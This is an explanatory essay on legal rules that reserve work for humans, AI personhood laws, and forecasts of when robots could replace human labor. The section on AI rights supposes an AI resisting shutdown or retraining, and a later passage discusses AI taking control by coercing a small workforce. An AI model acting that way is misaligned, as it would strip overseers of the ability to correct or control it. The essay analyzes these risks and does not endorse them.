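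## What people can sell because the law requires a person

Companies may also need people because the law requires them, regardless of what robots can do. A company with enough machines to run a hospital or a taxi fleet may still need someone to hold a license, approve a decision or answer to a court. Even people without shares or land have legal rights and duties that machines lack, and they may be able to charge companies for exercising those rights or taking on those duties.

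### What the law reserves for persons

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Corporations have it too: they can own property, sign contracts and be liable for harm, though they can't vote, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes. A company can therefore satisfy many rules that require a "person," so those rules create little work for people. People have something only they can sell when a rule requires a human being, or "natural person."

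When a machine can't own property, a company usually can. *H. B. No. 469*, an Ohio General Assembly bill that has not become law, would bar an AI system from owning real estate, intellectual property or financial accounts. Its assets would belong to whoever was responsible for the system, including a company. Contracts don't need much human time either. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two computer programs make a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if nobody reads it.

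Since 2018, American rules against money laundering have required banks to identify a human being who controls a company before opening its account, but one person can control hundreds of companies. Someone also has to pay when a machine does damage, but the company itself can do that. In California, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

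Professional licenses more often require a human. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a Delaware law, in effect since April 2026, that bars any nonhuman entity from holding a license as a nurse, physician or physician assistant. Some rules on supervising machines also require a human. In Germany, a driverless car needs a "technical supervisor," a natural person who can switch it off remotely and approve maneuvers.

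### Laws on AI personhood in late 2026

No American state treats an AI system as a legal person, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to prevent it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts and legislators from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, plants, land or the weather. Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes AI, software and every type of machine from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

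Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March for a bill to bar AI from legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for a self-driving car crash, Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports. In Ohio, the sponsor of the bill on property also chairs the House technology committee. He said in November that none of the state's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

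These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no such rights before. They mainly stop judges from recognizing AI systems as legal persons later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging Utah's law in court because it thinks the legislature has taken over a decision that belongs to judges.

The European Union doesn't recognize AI persons either. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons," but in 2020 it concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The EU's AI Act does create work for human supervisors. For example, once its rules for high-risk systems apply, employers that use AI to screen job applicants will have to assign trained people to oversee it. When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face, two people will have to confirm the match before anyone acts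 on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

In the United Kingdom, every company must have at least one human director. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a patent application can't name an AI system as the inventor.

### One supervisor for many machines

Better robots lower the break-even wage for manual work, but they don't exempt a company from a rule that requires a human supervisor. They can even make the supervisor more valuable. Suppose a taxi driver costs $30 an hour and automated driving costs $10, so each driverless car saves $20 an hour. If one supervisor can legally cover 20 cars, hiring that person saves the company $400 an hour. If the cost of automated driving then falls to $4 an hour, the supervisor is worth $520 an hour.

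The number of jobs depends on how many machines each person may supervise. Under American rules for small drones, a pilot may fly only one at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. Driverless taxis need far fewer people per vehicle. In 2023 Cruise, a taxi company owned by General Motors, said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. These assistants mostly respond to requests from the cars' software, so the figures reflect how few people the work requires, and a law might require more.

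| Cars per supervisor | Supervisors needed to replace a million drivers | Most a company could pay per hour | Cost per car at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $20 | $60.00 |
| 20 | 50,000 | $400 | $3.00 |
| 43 | About 23,000 | $860 | $1.40 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $0.06 |

The table uses the original saving of $20 per car. If each car needs its own supervisor, a company can't pay that person more than $20 an hour, so it keeps its $30 drivers unless supervisors accept less than drivers earn. If each supervisor handles 43 cars, the company can easily pay them twice what drivers earn, but it needs only about 2% as many people.

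Supervisors might earn far less than the most a company could pay. As with the heat-pump installers, pay would stay high only while few people can qualify, for example because the law requires an engineering degree, a local license or years of experience. Without such a requirement, companies can hire abroad. Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where pay is lower.

A supervisor who is personally liable also has to consider that the risk of prosecution grows with the number of robots. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that gets its supervisor prosecuted. Someone responsible for 43 robots faces a risk of about 0.4% a year, while someone responsible for 1,000 faces nearly 10%. The second person would probably want much more money, or real control over the robots.

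A human also offers a fear of punishment. Critics of companies run entirely by AI argue that people behave better because they could lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). When the risk is financial, though, a signature is worth little unless the signer has money to lose. A promise to cover $1 million in damage is worth more from a millionaire than from a laid-off driver with $2,000 in savings.

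Even a broad supervision rule would create jobs for only a small part of the workforce. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States. If machines did all their work and the rule required one human supervisor for every 43 machine workers, about 3.7 million people would work as supervisors.

### Companies that need people only on paper

People have sold the use of their names before. The Edwards report, a British government review from 1998, estimated that the roughly 575 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships. Three residents appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 each. A director of 2,000 companies who worked full time could give each one about an hour a year.

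At that rate, a million companies run by AI would need only 500 human directors. India limits most people to 20 directorships at a time, so a million companies there would need at least 50,000. A legislature could create more of these jobs by setting a lower limit, but companies would then have to pay people who might do almost nothing.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that a company might not need any people after it is set up. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he describes a person who forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member. The person signs an agreement that the company will act on a computer program's decisions, gives the company some money, and resigns. The company still exists and can own property and make contracts, so the program can effectively do both without being a legal person.

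This depends on whether the company can survive without members. Under the uniform law many states have used as a model, an LLC must close after 90 consecutive days without a member. Two companies might try to avoid this by becoming each other's only member, though a court could reject the arrangement. Laws against AI personhood may not prevent it, because the legal person is the company rather than the program. Ohio's bill would block it more directly by banning AI systems from serving as managers or directors.

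John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, similarly argued in a 2023 *Science* paper he co-wrote that the law in several states doesn't clearly stop an AI from running a company, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. He and Delaware's Secretary of State have since proposed officially recognizing such companies. Under their proposal, an AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company," which could own property, take on debts and go to court in its own name (Fortune, 2026).

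Under Delaware's draft law, the company would need no directors, managers or employees. It would need one member to provide enough money, but that member could be another company. The member would not have to pay the company's debts except in cases such as fraud or underfunding. This would leave people with very little to sell besides the use of their money.

Limited liability could also make it harder for victims to collect damages. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split a business into many of them, each with little money. Suppose a company with $1 million owns 100 delivery robots, and one causes $500,000 in damage. The victim can recover the full amount, but would get only $10,000 if the owner had put each robot in its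 own company with $10,000. Governments might respond by requiring a human guarantor, but only wealthy people could do that job.

### Relaxed rules

Delaware legislators were due to consider the draft in January 2027. It would create a 30-month trial in a "regulatory sandbox," a program in which approved companies operate under special rules. According to Spotlight Delaware, applicants could ask a committee of officials to exempt them from any state regulation, code provision or licensing agreement. In principle, that could include the rule that only humans can be licensed nurses, though the committee could refuse.

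Delaware has a financial reason to accommodate such companies. It collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies incorporated there, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada have begun to draw some of them away. Supporters of the plan also argue that AI businesses will otherwise move offshore. If they are right, a state that requires human directors may lose companies to one that doesn't. Rules about work done in person are harder to avoid, because a hospital in Ohio can't treat its patients under Delaware's nursing laws.

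Opposition could slow the proposal. The chair of the US House's main investigative committee wrote to Delaware's governor in October that the proposal could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, said in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that there was no overall plan to deal with the harm these companies could cause. A serious accident could persuade legislators to require more human supervisors.

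### Letting AI systems own property and trade

Legal rights for AI could end the demand for human stand-ins more completely. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, mainly to prevent conflict between AI and people. People may want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI may want to stop them. Each side then has a reason to attack first, even though both would be better off at peace.

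Trade can change that calculation by making peace more valuable. The numbers in the next table are invented to show how.

| What happens | Value without trade | Value with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the peace | 10 each | 15 each |
| Only one side attacks | 12 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 12 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both sides attack | 4 each | 4 each |

Without trade, each side does better to attack whatever the other does, because 12 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 0. With trade, each side does better to keep the peace unless it expects an attack, so both need some reason to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein think contracts can build that trust through many small exchanges. A general promise to treat AI well would be less convincing, because people could break it whenever they liked.

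The proposal could also make AI systems more accountable, because an AI with its own money has something to lose. AI Frontiers suggests that a court could fine it or cut off its access to compute. But if an AI can pay its own damages, companies have less need for a human to bear the liability. A right to hold professional licenses would reduce the need for people further, because a license for one AI doctor could allow any number of copies to practice.

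The main objection is that a right to trade doesn't make human labor worth buying. In the table, trade is worth 5 to the AI. If robots improve until people's work is worth only 1, peace is worth 11 to the AI and attacking 12, so the reason for peace disappears along with the demand for labor. People could still trade land or power stations they owned, but that would help owners more than people who live on wages.

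Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that AI personhood would be unjustified and disastrous, and they recommend control by natural persons, among other measures. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) expects a substantial push for AI personhood soon from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves. If governments kept people in control, some jobs that the law requires a person to do could last long after robots had taken over manual work.

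Those jobs would keep a few qualified people in paid work longer. For most others, the right to vote may be the most useful right that comes with being a person, though they can't sell it. They could vote to tax the owners of machines or to require more human supervisors. Giving AI systems full citizenship could remove that protection too, since a company could create enough copies to outvote everyone else.

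## Forecasts and precedents for how long the period lasts

Forecasts about AI and work often give a year without making clear what ends then. It could be the need for human labor, wages that people can live on, or paid work of any kind. Many forecasters also reason from earlier machines that took decades to spread, although capable AI might remove some of the causes of those delays.

### A world that could run without people

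The best-known forecast of when human labor will no longer be needed concerns self-sufficient AI. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died, using the chips, factories and robots already in place.

At first the AI systems would mainly have to keep the power on and repair whatever broke. They could run more copies by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would need more chips, so robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers, and build new data centers and power stations. This is a stricter test than keeping production going, because the systems would also have to expand and find substitutes for materials that run out.

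The robots must also already be doing the work. If AI could run power stations but people still ran most of them, and those people died, the electricity might fail before robots could take over.

In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expects AI and chip companies to adopt automation within a couple of years of it becoming possible. They face less regulation than businesses that sell to consumers, they already automate as much of their own work as they can, and they could take over from suppliers that moved too slowly.

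Lee expects it to take far longer. In a later debate with Cotra, he gave less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a median of 50 years, or about 2076. He also gave a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

### Why their dates are 40 years apart

Companies already make tens of thousands of humanoids, and Cotra and Lee agree that most aren't very useful. Cotra thinks inadequate software is the main reason, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could put every existing robot to work at once, and the question becomes how many robots an AI population needs.

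Lee also thinks robots' bodies are inadequate. He doubts that today's robot hands can do what human hands do, and he worries even more about wear. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, however good its software is.

Suppose each repair costs $1,000. For a robot that works around the clock, repairs cost about $6 an hour if it breaks down every week and about 11 cents an hour if it breaks down once a year. Nobody has published repair records for humanoids that have worked for several years, so Lee's objection is hard to confirm or dismiss.

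Once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, Lee expects that making 100 million to a billion that are cheap to run and easy to repair will take another 10 to 20 years. That isn't much slower than the production estimates given earlier. This stage accounts for less than half of his 50 years, so most of the gap between him and Cotra must come from how long they expect to wait for a good enough robot.

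They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable. She adds that AI may learn well enough to master the work by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

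Lee isn't sure that automating chip plants would be very profitable. It would save thousands of salaries, but the machines might not run any faster. Cotra replies that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC isn't expanding quickly enough to meet the demand for AI chips, so companies would pay a lot for plants they could build and staff anywhere.

Lee's thought experiment probably overstates the problem, because the workers vanish before anyone can learn from them. In a gradual transition, AI systems could watch workers for years. His argument is stronger for the many small suppliers that make one chemical or one valve, because recording what their workers know would make less money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work, much as one language model can now write both essays and code.

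Lee allows some chance of "never" because steel and plastic may be unable to match flesh at some tasks. Airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers can't build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Cotra suggests that very intelligent AI might avoid the problem by designing tiny, self-copying machines based on biology. Lee concedes that smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Such machines could make the period much shorter than any estimate based on robot factories, but there is no precedent from which to estimate a date.

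### A small workforce with earpieces

Cotra also asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which AI systems could sustain themselves with the help of only a thousand people. These people would need no special skills because they would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them. Lee agrees that a society where AI directs people this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, but he still thinks it would need tens of millions of people rather than a thousand.

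Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If both guesses are right, better AI might greatly increase how much those people produce without reducing how many are needed.

Cotra cares how many human workers an AI would need because the number affects the risk that AI takes control from humanity. An AI that depends on millions of workers would need much of society to cooperate, but one that needs only a few thousand might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers.

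The number of workers AI needs also affects pay. Human labor could be essential to production and still pay very little if far more people can do the work than are needed. Suppose AI needs 10,000 workers and a million people could follow its instructions. If all 10,000 walked out and nobody took their places, production would stop, so together they could demand a lot. But the AI could replace any one of them with someone from the other 990,000, so a worker bargaining alone could demand very little.

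### What would change their minds

Cotra would like someone to map everything that goes into producing AI, from mines to chip plants, and count the people each step needs. If her forecast is on track, those counts should fall over the next few years, whether humanoids or simpler machines take over the work. She would also track how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving for a couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

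Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. If robots improve quickly but companies make few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that employers still need people to work alongside simpler machines. If cheap, reliable humanoids multiply quickly, that would suggest he was wrong.

The rise in humanoid shipments in 2026 is only weak evidence against Lee, because most of the recent growth came from robots that serve or guide visitors. The evidence would be strong only if the robots did a large share of the work in ordinary factories and lasted for years.

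### When wages might fall below subsistence

Barnett's forecast is about what work pays, not whether the economy needs it. In January 2025 he guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. If the risk is spread evenly between those years, his guesses imply a 50% chance by about 2085.

He considers 1 in 3 by 2045 somewhat low. He chose it partly because he expects innovation to support wages for a while, and partly because laws may protect human workers, some customers may prefer a person, and companies may not yet trust AI to manage them.

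Cotra could be right about self-sufficient AI even if wages stay high for decades. Suppose AI becomes self-sufficient in 2036 but has only enough robots for its own mines, power stations and factories. Employers elsewhere would still have to hire people and might pay them well until 2060.

### When people get in the way

Another essay in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three stages of automation in an industry. At "adequacy," machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Farm machinery hasn't reached this stage, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without operators. At "parity," the industry would lose more output without its AI than without its people.

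At "supremacy," production would increase if the people left, so no positive wage would be worth paying. Chess has already reached this point, since a human partner can at best agree with every move the computer suggests.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. AI production, which includes chips and power stations, would follow as companies built enough robots and other machines. She thinks that once people get in the way of AI production, they would also get in the way of almost any physical goal an outsider could check, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. This excludes jobs where the customer is paying for a human being, such as some nursing.

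### Forecasts of what robots will be able to do

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. In mid-October 2026, forecasters answering those posted by the user exmateriae expected commercially available robots to be able to build IKEA furniture by themselves in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house in August 2032. They also gave a 60% chance that an organization or government would start a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, which could bring the surge in demand that Denain and Rivière assumed.

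Only 16 to 32 people answered each of these questions, and the estimates can change quickly. In June, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. By October, the estimated date was six months earlier, but the number of forecasters had also grown from 19 to 23, so the change may partly reflect who answered.

A robot that can build a house won't immediately replace builders. It might take three times as long or cost more, and only a hundred such robots might exist. Building a house is still the most informative of these tasks, because it involves heavy parts, uneven ground and a lot of work done by feel.

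Forecasts of AGI are even less useful for judging how long manual work will last. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, said 2047. But the survey defined AGI only in terms of non-physical work, so someone could expect AGI in 2030 and still expect plumbers to be in demand in 2060.

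Experts may also be underestimating how quickly AI software improves. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before the survey closed. This is weak evidence of how quickly robots' motors and hands will improve.

### Economists who expect people to keep working

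In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups what would happen under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios count AI as able to do a task only if it does the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

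The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Even if progress is rapid, economists expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now. AI would cause about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs. They expect the economy to grow by 3.5% a year, which would double it in 20 years. Binder's model assumes that AI can do all the work, and in it the economy doubles within a few years.

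The rapid scenario already has capable robots in 2030, so their arrival date can't explain most of the difference between these forecasts. The survey let respondents assume that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses would slow its use. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views of what capable AI would do to it than of how fast AI would improve.

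The 55% is also compatible with very low pay or high unemployment, because the labor force includes people who work for $2 an hour and people who are looking for a job and can't find one. The next table sorts the forecasts by topic.

| What the forecast concerns | Who made it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Production can continue and grow without people | Cotra, January 2026 | More likely than not by early 2036 |
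| Production can continue and grow without people | Lee, in his debate with Cotra | Less than 10% by 2046, median about 2076, 10–20% never |
| Wages no longer cover upkeep | Barnett, January 2025 | 1 in 3 by 2045, 2 in 3 by 2125 |
| No positive wage is worth paying | Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | After AI can produce itself without people |
| None of these: robots can build a small house | Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | August 2032 |
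| None of these: AI can do non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Median 2050 |
| None of these: adults working or looking for work | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |

### How long telephone operators lasted

AT&T, the American telephone company, took nearly a century to replace its operators, who once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, but AT&T didn't start installing it until the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, report that the company replaced operators in more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940.

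AT&T was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain its delay in automating telephone operators' work. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the operators' work affected almost everything else the company did. AT&T had to adapt both the business and the new equipment before the two would work together.

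Mechanical switching was also profitable only in larger markets. An automatic exchange that cost as much as 20 operators would save money in a city that employed 100 of them but lose money in a town that employed five. The town would keep its operators until the equipment got cheaper or the town grew.

A capable AI could remove part of the delay by planning the reorganization, and a robot that could operate the existing switchboard would make the reorganization unnecessary. General-purpose robots would also help in small towns, because one machine could work at the exchange in the morning and unload trucks in the afternoon. A specialized machine, even one designed by an AI, still wouldn't be worth buying until there was enough work for it to pay for itself.

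AT&T's automation of call switching makes Cotra's predicted delay of a couple of years look short. Switching calls is a narrow task that AT&T had strong reasons to automate, yet 20 years after it started, it had converted only half of its network. But AT&T didn't have AI engineers who could redesign every exchange at the same time.

### Why farmers kept their horses

Tractors took about half a century to replace horses on American farms. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri studied their spread between 1910 and 1960 and concluded that farmers had good reasons to wait. Tractors kept getting better, and although working with horses took a lot of labor, it stayed worthwhile until farm wages rose.

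AI could speed up the improvement of robots, but it might also keep human labor worth buying for longer by lowering wages. Suppose a robot does an hour of human work for $8. If hiring a person for that hour costs $10, employers will buy robots. But if so many people lose office jobs that hiring someone for manual work costs only $6, employers will keep hiring people until robots cost less than that.

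### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Starship's sidewalk robots and Waymo's taxis are more recent precedents. They mainly do navigation, and Epoch AI reports that companies already use robots commercially for this kind of work, but not for most industrial and household tasks.

Lee suspects that repair and labor costs have held Starship back. AI that could design sturdier robots and control other robots to repair them would remove much of those costs, but it wouldn't increase demand for lunch deliveries.

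Waymo first had to deal with rare situations. Ten years ago, according to Lee, its software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. If a car meets 20 difficult situations an hour, 99% means a mistake every five hours on average, while 99.99% means one every 500 hours. It is just as uncertain how long it would take to make a robot plumber reliable if it can do nearly all of the work but sometimes floods the kitchen.

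Waymo's fleet was still small after its software worked, with roughly 3,000 cars in early 2026. If the fleet doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years to reach 300,000. Brooks argues that making a service work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He once spent over 20 minutes on the phone with customer support and was still dropped off at the wrong place.

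A capable AI could handle the rare situations, answer the phone and adapt the software to each new city, but Waymo would still need permits and cars. People also tend to cite these cases because they were slow. American fighter plane production grew much faster during the Second World War, because the government wanted the planes badly enough to reorganize whole industries.

### Three illustrative scenarios

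The following scenarios illustrate how the main delays add up and are not forecasts. Each combines the year AI becomes able to control robots well enough for most manual work, the growth of robot production after that, and the extra time employers and governments need before the robots are in use.

Capable control arrives in 2030 in the fast scenario, close to the Metaculus date for building a computer, and in 2050 in the slow one, the experts' median for AGI in non-physical work. The fast scenario's growth rate is close to a doubling about every 13 months, as implied by Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (reported by Fortune, 2026). The slow scenario uses a doubling time of about three years, the current average across five types of robot. The adoption delays range from Cotra's couple of years to the 20 years AT&T needed for half of its network.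 The middle values are judgments between these extremes.

All three assume that companies make a million robots in the first year after capable control arrives, and that each robot works around the clock at a person's speed, replacing 4.2 full-time workers. Replacing 50 million people, one reading of Cotra's "tens of millions" who sustain today's AI, would take about 12 million robots, and replacing a billion would take about 240 million.

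| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable robot control | 2030 | 2036 | 2050 |
| Robot production doubles every | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Adoption delay | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Robots replace 50 million workers | 2036 | 2052 | 2077 |
| Robots replace a billion workers | 2040 | 2060 | 2088 |

The row for 50 million workers is a rough guide to when production could continue without people, if robots can also do the residual tasks. The row for a billion is a better guide to when robots stop being scarce and wages in rich countries start to fall toward the cost of running a robot. The 50-million dates in the fast and slow scenarios are close to Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, but this doesn't support either forecast, because the scenarios' inputs are guesses too.

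To see which input matters most, the next table starts from the middle scenario and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Billion workers replaced, with the fast value | Billion workers replaced, with the slow value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of capable control | 2054 | 2074 | 20 years |
| Adoption delay | 2052 | 2070 | 18 years |
| Production growth | 2054 | 2064 | 10 years |

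The date of capable control affects the result most, but the adoption delay matters almost as much, and choosing different ranges could reverse the order. If employers prepared their workplaces while factories were still making the robots, the two delays would overlap, and the middle scenario would end in 2050 instead of 2060.

The number of robots made in the first year also matters. If companies were already making 10 million a year when capable control arrived, the middle scenario would reach a billion workers in 2053, and the slow scenario would end in 2079 instead of 2088. Such a head start is more likely if control arrives late, because manufacturers would have had years to build factories for simpler robots. If every robot wore out after only three years, the slow scenario would take three years longer, and the other two about one year longer.
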